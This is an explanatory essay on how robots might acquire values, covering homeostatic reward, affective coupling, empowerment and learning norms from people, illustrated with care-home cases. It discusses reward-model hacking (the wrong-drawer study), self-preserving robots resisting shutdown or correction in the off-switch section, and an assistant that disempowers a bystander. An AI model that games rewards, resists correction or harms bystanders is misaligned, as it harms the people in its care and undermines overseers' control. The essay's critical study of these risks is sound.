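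The simulation shows only that the fourth premise could be true. Rohde and Di Paolo chose this agent for its simplicity, and it had just two on-off sensors. Evolution had selected its signal for tracking distance during one style of movement, never for guiding learning, so it is not very surprising that the signal guided learning badly. The task also didn't require long-term adaptation, which Rohde and Di Paolo say is crucial to change in later experiments. A signal that evolved in agents with many styles of movement might depend less on any one of them.

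Di Paolo, De Jaegher and Rohde (2010) concede in a later chapter, *Horizons for the enactive mind*, that the deterioration is hardly surprising. They also discuss an agent that drifted back to the right behaviour. Di Paolo had evolved a light-seeker whose simulated neurons adjust their own connections to keep their activity within a target range. When he swapped its left and right sensors, it at first moved away from the light. Over time it returned to approaching the light, although its ancestors had never experienced such a change. The standard was part of the changing system and survived a serious disruption. But the agent sought light because Di Paolo had selected for agents that did, so a person had still chosen what was good.

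The third premise seems sound, but it matters more for animals than for robots. Rohde and Di Paolo were mainly interested in living things, whose bodies constantly replace their own material, and it is hard to see how any part of an animal could stay unchanged. Both papers accept, however, that engineers can hold the meaning of the signal fixed in a robot with a limited range of behaviour, and that some have done so. The drawback is that the robot's most basic standard then comes from its designers. Such a robot can still acquire standards that nobody gave it, as Darwin VII did when it learned to like stripes, but it learned this only because stripes occurred together with conductance. So if a robot is meant to discover what is good by living among people, it matters who chose its equivalent of conductance.

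Krichmar and Hwu, by contrast, consider it an unsolved problem that artificial value systems have so little connection to the robot's body, since real hunger and pain give an animal's values an urgency that a number in a program lacks. One remedy they suggest is to tie a robot's hunger to its battery level. A battery reading falls as the charge runs down, no matter how the robot moves, so this signal would be more likely to keep its meaning than one based on which side the light is on.

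### Standards that change without coming loose

A reward signal might also be partly fixed. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested this in a simulated world of small creatures that eat, reproduce, die and learn. Their reward is a weighted sum of seven components. The initial weights included 0.3 per unit of food eaten, 1 per child produced and 0.3 per coin picked up. The coins are useless, and collecting them takes time and energy. The penalty for pain, which includes dying early, stays fixed as an anchor for the other components.

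The other coefficients change from one generation to the next. When a creature becomes a mother, the program compares the reward it has earned from each component with the amount expected for its lineage by that age. If it has earned more from coins than expected, its child inherits a slightly higher coin coefficient, and if less, a slightly lower one. On its own, this rule would only exaggerate the creatures' existing behavior. But creatures that chase coins have fewer children, so most of the next generation descends from those that don't.

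When the creatures' behaviour was fixed, a steady supply of 50 or more coins every ten seconds always wiped out the population. When the supply rose gradually, creatures that kept learning under a fixed reward lasted about 50% longer than those that didn't learn, but they also died out, because they were getting better at collecting coins. When the reward coefficients could change, the population survived a supply of more than 250 coins every ten seconds. The coefficient for coins fell below those for eating and reproduction, and the creatures picked up nearby coins but no longer left food to fetch them. The coin coefficient rose to its maximum when Bailey made the coins nourishing and fell almost to zero when he made them poisonous.

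This is good evidence that standards don't have to be either strictly fixed or drifting, although it comes from a modest number of simulation runs. But when the creatures' bodies could evolve as well as their rewards, the population collapsed under the faster rise in coins, though it flourished under the slower one. The standards stayed useful because creatures with bad coefficients tended to die before leaving many descendants, and no care home could apply that kind of selection to its robots while they were looking after people. Selection also doesn't protect anyone else. If coins had fed the creatures that collected them but harmed another species, the coin coefficient would presumably have gone up.

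Current robots face a version of the light-seeker's problem. Many of them learn from a reward model, a neural network trained to score a robot's performance from camera images and an instruction. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that when researchers used one of these models to train a robot to open a drawer, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When they trained it on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, only the success rate rose. The reward model did score successes above failures, but it also scored opening the wrong drawer above getting almost nowhere, which was how the untrained robot usually failed. Training therefore favoured opening the wrong drawer as well as the right one. As with the agent and its light, the signal was fairly accurate for the robot's original behaviour but became less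 accurate once training changed that behaviour.

Engineers have partial protections. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) estimates a robot's progress both forward and backward, and largely ignores a new estimate when the two disagree, because disagreement tends to mean the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. Engineers can also penalise a robot for departing too far from a trusted earlier policy. In the light-seeker, that would have kept the agent close to the style of movement that gave its signal a meaning, but it would also have limited what the agent could learn. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that such a penalty limits drift but does not repair a reward that is out of date or open to exploitation.

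Another safeguard is to keep some judges out of the training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of the systems that score robots, warns that a scorer's measured accuracy overstates its worth once a robot has trained on it. It describes testing the trained robot against a panel of other scorers to see whether the robot has really improved or has only learned to please its own scorer. For the robot that counts raised hands, a nurse could serve as the panel by asking residents whether they like its visits, as long as nobody feeds their answers back into its reward.

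## Can a robot's own needs lead it to care for others?

Some neuroscientists think a robot's concern for other people could start from its own needs, such as keeping its battery charged. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, complain that engineers usually treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose robots with a goal of their own, self-preservation, modeled on homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, chemistry and other internal states within limits it can survive. Such a robot might have a soft skin full of sensors. A cut would endanger its insides, so it would have to detect and repair the damage. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that this danger matters because a robot that people keep charged, wired and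 at a comfortable temperature has no use for signals that something is wrong.

A robot that looks after itself doesn't necessarily look after anyone else, so Man and Damasio suggest two rules, "feel good" and "feel empathy". They expect an "obligatory link" between the robot's feelings and other people's to make it ethical and sociable. According to Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, human sociopaths can learn to recognise distress and say suitable things without feeling any concern. A machine that only recognises emotions and responds to them would be much like a sociopath. Damasio therefore wants AI to behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

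It is hard to test whether a machine like this would feel anything, but easier to test whether it would help others, and researchers have begun to do so in simulation.

### Reward for getting back to normal

Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns bodily needs into a reward. Each internal state has a set point, and the homeostatic drive, $D$, measures how far the agent is from it. In a formula that the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced, the reward is the amount by which the drive falls from one step to the next:

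$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. This is a value system with preset criteria, since people choose the set points.

Suppose that an agent's energy, $s$, has a set point of 0, that $D = s^2$, that a meal adds 0.1 and that $\beta = 100$. If the agent is at −0.5, a meal lowers its drive from 0.25 to 0.16 and gives a reward of 9. If it is at −0.1, the same meal gives a reward of 1. If it is already at 0, the meal takes it past the set point and gives a reward of −1. So the agent has a reason to eat when it is hungry and to stop when it is full. It also can't gain reward overall by starving itself before a big meal, because it loses as much reward getting hungry as it gets back by eating.

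### Food for a partner

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used this reward to test when one simulated agent will help another. They based their first task on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one could reach it. One agent, the possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to the partner, which cannot act. Each agent is either fed or hungry. A fed agent that gets no food becomes hungry with probability 0.1 at each step and stays hungry until it gets some. A run ends when either agent has been hungry for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

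Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor. In two of them they used affective coupling, which makes another agent's need count as part of the possessor's own drive:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}, \quad w = 0.5$$

| Version | Sees partner's state | Partner's need counts | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | yes | no | rarely passed food |
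| Affective | no | yes | passed food often, without knowing when the partner was hungry |
| Full | yes | yes | passed food more selectively, when the partner was hungry |

Over 20 training runs per version, only the two coupled versions learned to keep both agents alive for long.

Helping took more work in the second task, where the partner was trapped at one end of a row of five positions and the food was at the other. The possessor had to fetch food, carry it along the row and hand it over. In the third task, both agents moved freely around a two-dimensional field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Again, only coupled agents learned to help. In one recorded run, an agent collected a food pellet and took it to its stranded partner, which then moved again.

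### How much does the partner have to count?

Yoshida and Man point out that in the first task, eating is always best for the possessor's own needs. They don't calculate how large $w$ must be to change this, but their numbers allow a simple illustration with a fed possessor, a hungry partner, $\beta$ set to 1, and only one step of lookahead. The drive is about 0.05 for a fed agent and 3.00 for a hungry one.

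If the possessor eats, it stays fed and nothing changes. If it passes the food, it has a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry, which raises its own expected drive by $0.1 \times (3.00 - 0.05) = 0.295$. The partner's drive falls by 2.95, and the possessor counts $w$ times that. Passing is therefore better if

$$2.95\,w > 0.295, \quad \text{that is, if } w > 0.1$$

With $w = 0.5$ the expected gain is $1.475 - 0.295 = 1.18$. With $w = 0$ there is a loss and no gain, even if the possessor sees that its partner is hungry. The cognitive version's failure therefore follows almost entirely from how Yoshida and Man set up the task.

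By the same arithmetic, a hungry possessor with $w = 0.5$ should feed itself first, because eating lowers its own drive by 2.95 and passing counts for only 1.475. A fed possessor that can't see its partner should pass food once the chance that the partner is hungry exceeds about 11%. That chance is already 19% after the partner has gone two steps without food, which would explain why the affective version passed food so often.

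The threshold for helping depends on what the helper gives up. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) tested a small hand-built agent that did no learning. It passed its food to its partner only if the weight on the partner was above about 0.91. The agent started with 0.55 units of energy, so it could make good use of the food itself. Eating the food left it with 0.79 and its partner with 0.19, while passing it left them with 0.54 and 0.44.

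Sanyal also tested whether the coupling caused the helping. When Sanyal cut the coupling or replaced the partner's energy reading with a wrong one, the agent stopped helping, although its planner and available actions were the same. In a longer task, where the agent had to carry food down a corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough for the agent to help when moving and staying alive used little energy. When they used more, the agent didn't help at any weight up to 1. Sanyal limits the negative result to this design, in which information about the partner could affect the agent's choices only through the coupling.

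### Reading hunger from the outside

In most of these experiments the simulator gave the possessor its partner's true energy level, but a care-home robot has no such access to a resident. Yoshida and Man therefore tried a version in which the possessor had to work out its partner's state from the partner's expression. A fixed network converted each agent's energy into five numbers that anyone could see, a crude equivalent of a facial expression. The possessor knew its own energy and expression, so it could learn to calculate energy from expression. It then applied the same calculation to its partner's expression to estimate the partner's drive.

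In the row of five positions, an agent that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps. When the possessor saw the partner's expression but the partner's needs didn't count, runs averaged about 300 to 370 steps, roughly as long as if nobody had fed the partner. With coupling and a trained decoder, runs averaged 2,147 steps for the affective version and 2,625 or 2,812 for the full version, depending on whether the possessor also saw the raw expression or the decoded state. With coupling and an untrained decoder, runs still averaged between 1,125 and 1,628 steps, though their lengths varied widely. Yoshida and Man had not expected this result and say they need more experiments to understand it.

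The method works because both agents turn energy into expressions in exactly the same way. A robot's face doesn't go pale when its battery is low, so the robot can't learn what hunger looks like in a person by observing itself. Engineers could try to make robots' bodies more like human ones. *Artificial consciousness* describes work by Minoru Asada, who gave a robot a model of the nervous system's response to pain so that it might develop a kind of emotional contagion. Engineers could instead train the decoder on recordings of people whose condition nurses had assessed. This seems more practical, but the robot's understanding of people would then come from the nurses' assessments rather than from its own needs.

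Residents can also hide or fake their expressions, which the simulated agents couldn't do. A woman who doesn't want to be a nuisance may smile through a painful hip, and a man who wants company may groan whenever the robot moves away. Because the robot's reward depends on its estimate of their distress, it would neglect her and spend the afternoon with him. Staff could reduce such errors by having the robot ask residents how they feel and by giving it other evidence, such as records of how much each resident has eaten and drunk.

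### From mortality to care

The experiments put the partner's need into the possessor's drive by hand. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that something similar could develop by itself in a robot that can be damaged and can die. Damasio is one of the authors. The argument uses the idea of empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its future. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of actions, $A$, can carry about the state that results, $S'$:

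$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If chance plays no part, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that can drive to any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and one with a flat battery has 0.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A robot with a vulnerable body can end up in a terminal state, in which it can no longer act and from which it can't recover.
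2. It drifts towards such states unless it works to avoid them, so it needs a homeostatic drive to keep itself going.
3. Over a long and unpredictable future, the best way to satisfy that drive is to keep many options open, which means maximising empowerment.
4. Other agents can increase or reduce the robot's options, and cooperating with them often opens up more than competing does.
5. A robot that plans far enough ahead will therefore protect other agents' ability to act. Because it has no fixed boundary between itself and its surroundings, it may also come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.
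6. So a robot that begins by preserving itself can come to care for others.

The first three steps are reasonable for a robot designed this way, although a home could avoid the second by having staff do the maintenance. The fourth is plausible as a claim about what often happens. The fifth is the main difficulty, and the evidence that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite does not support it well enough.

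In one simulation, an agent tried to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. When it was given a "pet", it gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move around more. The researchers had not given it an explicit goal of helping, but they had included the pet's states among those it tried to vary. The other main evidence, from Yoshida and Man, points the other way, if anything. Their uncoupled agents had needs and could starve, but did not learn to help. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, an earlier version of the study, Yoshida and Man (2024) conclude that helping requires some motivation beyond each individual's own homeostasis.

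The third task is the most relevant, because an agent that had an accident could be saved only by its partner. Each agent therefore had a self-interested reason to keep its partner alive, but uncoupled agents didn't learn to do so. This is a weak test of an argument about long-term planning, though. While both agents could move, each had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. The learning method also discounted rewards by 1% per step, so being rescued 1,000 steps later counted for less than a ten-thousandth of being rescued immediately. Agents that planned further ahead might have learned to look after their partners.

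### Residents who can do nothing for the robot

Even a robot that planned decades ahead would depend on some people much more than on others. A care-home robot needs the technician who replaces its battery and the manager who pays for repairs, but not a resident with advanced dementia who can no longer speak. Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect partners to become part of the robot's self when their behaviour is reliable and coordinated with the robot's. That would do little for this resident, who may cling to the robot's arm one day and push it away the next. On either account, the robot would have the least reason to help the people who most need care.

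In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) ran a very simple simulation of two pendulums with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Two agents each controlled one pendulum and tried to maximise their own empowerment. When the agents were about equally strong, both pendulums could reach the upright position together. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to hold its own pendulum upright while the tendon restrained the weaker one. The dominant agent generally had more empowerment than either agent had when they cooperated, so maximising its own empowerment gave it no reason to cooperate.

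Shah and colleagues also programmed one agent to maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. The other agent could then get its pendulum upright in many cases where it had been too weak to do so alone. Seeking empowerment can therefore produce dominance, cooperation or help, depending on the agents' relative strength and on whose empowerment the designers tell them to seek. The agents planned only 1.3 seconds ahead, so this doesn't show that strong agents would still dominate if they planned over years. But a robot that can lift a person is much stronger than she is, and it's not obvious that planning further ahead would make it depend on her.

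People can also lose out when a robot is trying to help someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated assistant to help one user move around a small grid of walls and boxes while a bystander pursued its own goals. They tested assistants with different abilities and two objectives on 400 generated layouts. In 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the combination, the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence over its future than a randomly acting assistant did. The 96% came from an assistant that worked out the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. It did this repeatedly when the bystander moved near the user.

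In one layout, the bystander started in a corner with a box blocking its way out. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but learned to leave it there because the user never needed to go to that corner. In a care home, a robot that served one resident well could similarly leave another stuck behind a tea trolley.

Affective coupling does better here because it doesn't require the partner to be useful. Yoshida and Man's first partner could do nothing for the possessor, but the coupled possessor still fed it. Sanyal's agent lost no time if its partner died, since its run continued anyway. A robot that counts the needs of a woman with dementia among its own can help her even if she can do little for it.

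### Someone has to choose the weight

The obvious objection is that the designers put the concern there themselves by setting $w$ to 0.5. The mathematics supports it. If the coupled drive goes into the formula for homeostatic reward, the result splits into two parts:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(\text{fall in } D_{\text{self}}) + w\,\beta\,(\text{fall in } D_{\text{partner}})$$

The second part is a reward for reducing the partner's need. Yoshida and Man could have written it into the reward directly and got the same behaviour. Sanyal insists that coupling in the hand-built agent is more than a social bonus, because the partner's distress first changes how the agent regulates its own energy, and the planner receives only the result. The mechanism does differ, but a person still chose the coupling's weight.

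The formula also raises doubts about whether the robot needs to be vulnerable. None of the four versions left out the possessor's own drive. If one had, only the second part of the formula would have remained, and the possessor would presumably have fed its partner even more readily. So the experiments show that an agent will help if another's need counts in its reward, but they don't show that having its own needs makes it more helpful. The possessor did learn to read its partner's expressions through its own needs, though this depended on their having similar bodies.

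Defenders of coupling can reply that no agent chooses its first concerns, and that animals presumably got theirs from evolution. Yoshida and Man also specified very little of the conduct, since the agents learned for themselves to fetch food, carry it and find a stranded partner. Darwin VII, the robot that learned to prefer striped blocks, likewise combined a built-in standard with learned behaviour. A built-in weight may even help with reliability, because an inspector can look up $w$.

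But the inspector would also want to know what the weight applies to. Coupling makes the robot respond to a person's needs, which can differ from her wishes. If a resident near the end of her life has decided to stop eating, a robot coupled to her hunger earns reward by getting food into her. The Andersons' eldercare robot had a duty to respect autonomy, but the coupled drive has no equivalent. Designers could add a term for refusals, but they would then have to decide how much a refusal counts against hunger.

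They would also have to decide how much each person counts. Human empathy is a poor guide to this. *In praise of empathic AI* observes that people tire of empathising and tend to avoid it, especially with strangers and members of other groups, while AI appears to express it more steadily and fairly. A coupled robot could in principle give every resident the same weight. The coupling experiments had only one partner, so they didn't test this, but Yang and colleagues tried something similar by training an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where serving the user alone had harmed the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues note that there is no correct answer about whom to put first.

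Even with equal weights, the robot may underestimate the distress of the man with Parkinson's disease and so give him less help.

### A reason to avoid the off switch

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that a robot with a drive to preserve itself might resist being shut down or corrected. This risk follows from their own definitions. A robot that is permanently switched off can't influence anything, so its empowerment is zero. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore has the same kind of reason to avoid being switched off as to avoid falling downstairs.

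Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people. They offer no experiment to support this, and sharing a mortal condition hasn't made people easy to correct. They also expect an agent that has experienced irreversible losses to become cautious about drastic actions, which would be valuable in a machine strong enough to hurt someone. But scrapping the robot is also an irreversible loss, so the same caution would apply to that.

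Routine shutdowns may solve part of the problem. Christov-Moore and colleagues count a state as terminal only if the agent can't expect to continue from it. If staff switch the robot off every night and on again every morning, it could learn that being switched off is temporary and does it little harm. This wouldn't help when staff want to retire the robot or replace its policy after a serious mistake. Punishing it with a loss of power, as Wallach suggested, could make the problem worse. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to avoid detection.

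Man and Damasio rely on empathy to keep a self-preserving robot safe. Asimov's laws rank self-protection last, but coupling the robot's needs to another's through a weighted sum sets no such ranking. In the food-sharing example, a possessor with $w = 0.5$ fed its partner when it was full and itself when it was hungry. A care-home robot with the same weight might be walking a resident to the bathroom when its battery falls to 3%. If its own drive rises quickly enough as the battery runs down, it will leave her in the corridor and go to its charger. Designers could raise $w$ or cap the robot's own drive, but either change would give the robot's own needs less influence over its behavior.

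A robot that actually felt its needs would also raise a question about its welfare. *Artificial consciousness* reports a call for a moratorium on research into artificial consciousness until 2050, on the grounds that a conscious machine might suffer. Man and Damasio want their machines to have equivalents of feelings, so this worry applies to those machines more than to most robots.

Designers may be able to avoid much of this. The helping in these experiments came from counting the partner's need, so designers could let residents' needs drive the robot's learning. The robot would need no drive to survive, because an ordinary charging routine could manage its battery. Without needs of its own to learn from, it would have to learn from people what hunger or pain looks like.

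## What can a robot learn from people about right and wrong?

The people who show a robot what pain looks like can also teach it how to behave. The robot can watch how they react to one another, learn from their approval and correction, or infer what they value from their choices.

### Watching one person hit another

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) begin with a robot watching one agent hit another, who cries out. They want the robot to respond with something like anger or compassion, to reproach the attacker and, if necessary, to get in the attacker's way.

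The robot sees the blow and the victim's reaction, which it might detect from a whine, a grimace, a change of posture or even widening pupils. It then updates an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how good it is to take action $a$ in situation $s$. A robot normally adjusts this estimate after its own actions, but in this design it learns as if it had struck the blow itself, so the victim's cry lowers its estimate for hitting. It also learns to expect more blows from the same attacker. This expectation and its aversion to hitting let it step in sooner next time.

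Balkenius and colleagues think a robot needs seven competences for this:

- values of its own, based on the needs of its body
- a period of development among people
- social emotions, such as shame and pride
- the ability to learn by observing others
- the ability to see who caused what, and so who is responsible
- knowledge of what actions lead to, which it can search backwards from a result it wants to an action that produces it
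- the ability to infer other people's goals, so that it can tell helping from hindering

Shame and pride sound like the hardest of these to build, but the paper defines them simply. Shame is the expectation of social punishment, such as scorn, and pride is the expectation of social reward, such as praise. Once people have reacted, or failed to, the robot's new emotional state depends on how the outcome compares with what it expected:

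$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{expected}}$$

If the robot drops a tray and expects a scolding worth −4, but nobody says anything, its new state is $0 - (-4) = 4$, a kind of relief. If it expects thanks worth 3 and gets none, its new state is $0 - 3 = -3$, a kind of frustration.

A robot built this way would be ashamed of anything it expects people to blame it for. If it reported a carer for handling a resident roughly, and expected the other carers to scorn it for telling, it would be ashamed of having done the right thing.

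Balkenius and colleagues built no robot and ran no experiment to test this proposal, though they cite existing programs that do parts of the job, such as recognising facial expressions. They still claim that such robots would be "true moral agents" within the scope of the robots' own experience, which seems premature.

Reactions can mislead an observer. A resident may groan when a physiotherapist bends his stiff knee, and a robot that learns from groans will judge physiotherapy more negatively. Balkenius and colleagues expect experience to help, as it helps people tell a playful punch from a malicious one. A robot that remembers consequences might notice that the resident walks better a month later, but it would have to connect the improvement to the treatment. Balkenius and colleagues admit that their robot would struggle with a norm against flying a flag upside down, because it would have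 to know what the flag means.

The robot may also copy what it sees. Balkenius and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. The doll never cried out, and a resident who has given up protesting gives a robot just as little reason to think that rough handling is bad.

### Learning a rule nobody states

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can pick up local rules from people's conduct. Their opening example is a care robot that has to learn a home's unwritten expectations, such as when it may change the television channel and how residents queue for snacks.

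In the test, a model controls a newcomer in a simulated place such as a café, in a group of six to ten agents. Everyone is subject to one hidden rule, such as a ban on using a particular exit or a requirement to queue in a zigzag. Li and colleagues made the rules arbitrary so that the models couldn't just recall them. A red X visible to everyone appears on any agent that breaks the rule. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, and then has to complete tasks in new episodes without breaking it.

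The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of episodes, compared with 44.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the rule. The best human performance on each rule averaged 88.0%.

The models' beliefs about the rule improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw agents behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed it had to keep its distance from agents of another group. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but it kept the belief until it received a penalty itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

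A robot that learned like these models would have to wrong someone before it learned each rule. It might have to walk in on a resident undressing before it learned not to. Training doesn't yet fix this. Li and colleagues raised a small model's success on unfamiliar rules from 0% to 13.7% by training it on related exercises, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour. Their simulation was also easier to learn from than a care home, where disapproval may come late, in private or not at all.

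A robot also has to learn which rules matter most. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle suggests that children judge this by how strongly people respond when someone breaks a rule. This is a reasonable guide, but it isn't safe to rely on because people don't always react most strongly to the most serious mistakes. Residents may shout at a robot that changes the channel during a quiz show, and nobody may react when it leaves a call button out of reach.

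### Approval and correction

People can also respond to the robot's own conduct with praise, complaints, a sharp "stop" or an explicit instruction. The robot then updates its judgment of what it has just done or adds a new rule, and it eventually behaves in ways that the people around it accept. Malle notes that most instructions apply only in the setting where people give them, so the robot must store the setting too. A robot told to keep quiet at nap time should still raise the alarm about a fire.

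In *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI* (2018), the roboticists Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil propose that robots should learn socially acceptable behaviour instead of aiming at ideal ethics. They suspect that the debate has focused on the wrong questions, because it has concentrated on dilemmas that people can't agree about either. They see learning acceptable behaviour as a problem for developmental robotics, since a robot can learn it by interacting with people. Their roadmap sets out questions and experiments for future research. It calls for social rewards, and for learning methods that go beyond plain reinforcement learning by using "needs" to connect rewards with goals.

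This modest aim is sensible because a care home can't wait for ethicists to agree, and most of what residents object to is worth avoiding anyway.

But people sometimes approve of conduct that is wrong. Suppose a woman with dementia wanders at night, and a robot learns to park itself in front of her chair so that she can't stand. The night staff are grateful, her neighbours sleep better, and after a while she stops trying to get up. All the reactions the robot receives are favourable, and it hasn't faked or manipulated any of them. More feedback from the same people will only strengthen the habit.

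Balkenius and colleagues accept that their robot would learn to act on what people think is right, which may differ from what is right. They reply that philosophers are still discussing what is right. The robot's morality would depend on where it spent its "formative years", but they would still call it moral because it would act consistently with its own appraisals. This standard is too weak, since the robot in front of the chair is also perfectly consistent.

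Defenders of social acceptance have a better reply: more people should be asked. The woman's daughter or an inspector would probably object if they saw what was happening. Asking more people helps whenever they have better standards than the night staff and see what the robot does.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for AI agents that go beyond superficial compliance with norms, and suggests contractualist reasoning as one way to achieve this. Contractualism judges conduct by whether the people it affects could reasonably reject the principle behind it. The woman could surely reject a principle that lets staff trap her in a chair for their own convenience. A robot that reasoned this way would get the case right, but the test would come from its designers rather than from anyone's approval.

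### Teachers who disagree or mean harm

Many systems learn which robot actions are appropriate from ratings pooled across people, but *StARS* (2026) warns that pooling can hide meaningful disagreement. If five residents rate the robot's night-time visits at +2 and five rate them at −2, the average is 0, so the robot would treat the visits as neutral even though no resident does. Learning each person's preference separately would work for bedrooms, but it wouldn't settle how loud the television should be in a shared lounge.

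Malle says a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn does. But a care home's community includes staff who want to finish their rounds, relatives who want to prevent falls and residents who want some peace, so someone still has to decide whose reactions count most.

Some people deliberately teach bad conduct. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it many racist and abusive messages, it began posting such messages itself, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

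Engineers can respond by letting only trusted people teach a robot and checking what it has learned before the change takes effect. These precautions would stop a visitor from training the care-home robot to hand over residents' purses. But the checkers need a standard that the teachers can't alter. And if the home trusts only its staff to teach, the woman in the chair loses whatever influence her protests might have had.

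### Working back from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning lets a robot learn from a record of someone's choices, without anyone having to give it feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from rewards, while the inverse method looks for rewards that would explain the choices. The robot updates its estimate of the rewards as it receives the choices, and ends up with an explicit account of what the person seems to value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that such an account is often more useful than imitation when a machine has to work in new environments or do better than the person it watched.

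The robot also has to assume something about how people choose. A common assumption is that they are noisily rational, so that better options are more likely but not certain:

$$P(\text{option}) \propto e^{\text{value of the option}}$$

If one option is worth 2 more than another, the person should choose it about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the method to learn how much weight simulated agents give to different values. They use "value system" to mean this set of weights, not the part of a robot that produces its reward signal. Their program first learns what each value means in a particular setting from pairs of action sequences, each pair scored by how much better one sequence serves the value than the other. It then infers an agent's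 weights from its behaviour.

One of their examples compares two driving routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at $2(-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6$ and the motorway at $2(-2.1) - 1.2 = -5.4$. She takes the motorway, even though it is less efficient and she cares more about efficiency. An observer who looked at only one trip could easily conclude that she cares more about sustainability.

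Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the program in two simulated environments. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise weighs professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk). In Roadworld, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The researchers then used the learned weights to predict which of two randomly chosen action sequences an agent would prefer. The predictions were correct more than 99% of the time in Firefighters and at least 95% of the time in Roadworld.

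These are good results under favourable conditions. The researchers had programmed the agents to choose by weighing the listed values. The program worked from the agents' actual policies, whereas a robot would have to estimate a person's policy from a limited number of observations. Learning what each value meant took 10,000 comparisons in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld, which would be a lot to ask of a care home's staff.

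Even so, the program sometimes got the weights wrong. One Roadworld driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Both sets of weights led to the same routes, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. The two sets could lead to different choices on a new road that was fast but required a lot of fuel.

### Why does the carer knock?

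The same ambiguity could affect how a robot treats residents. Say it has watched a carer at 500 bedroom doors. Each time she knocked, someone called "come in", and she went in. She may respect the residents' privacy, she may be afraid of complaints, or she may knock out of habit. These explanations come apart at the door of a resident who can't speak, when nobody is in the corridor:

| Why she knocks | What she does when nobody is watching |
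|---|---|
| Respect for privacy | knocks, waits, and opens the door slowly |
| Fear of complaints | walks straight in |
| Habit | knocks and walks in without waiting |

All three explanations predict a knock at each of the 500 doors. If the robot starts by giving each a probability of 1/3, the evidence leaves it where it began:

$$P(\text{privacy} \mid \text{500 knocks}) = \frac{1 \times \frac13}{1 \times \frac13 + 1 \times \frac13 + 1 \times \frac13} = \frac13$$

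Watching the carer at another 500 doors like these would not show the robot whether she respects privacy or fears complaints. Yet it still has to act when it reaches the silent resident's door, and if it has concluded that she fears complaints, it will walk in on everyone who can't complain. It could learn more by seeing what she does when she is alone, but she may act differently when the robot's camera is there. Asking her would also help, although a carer who feared complaints would have a reason to say that she respects privacy.

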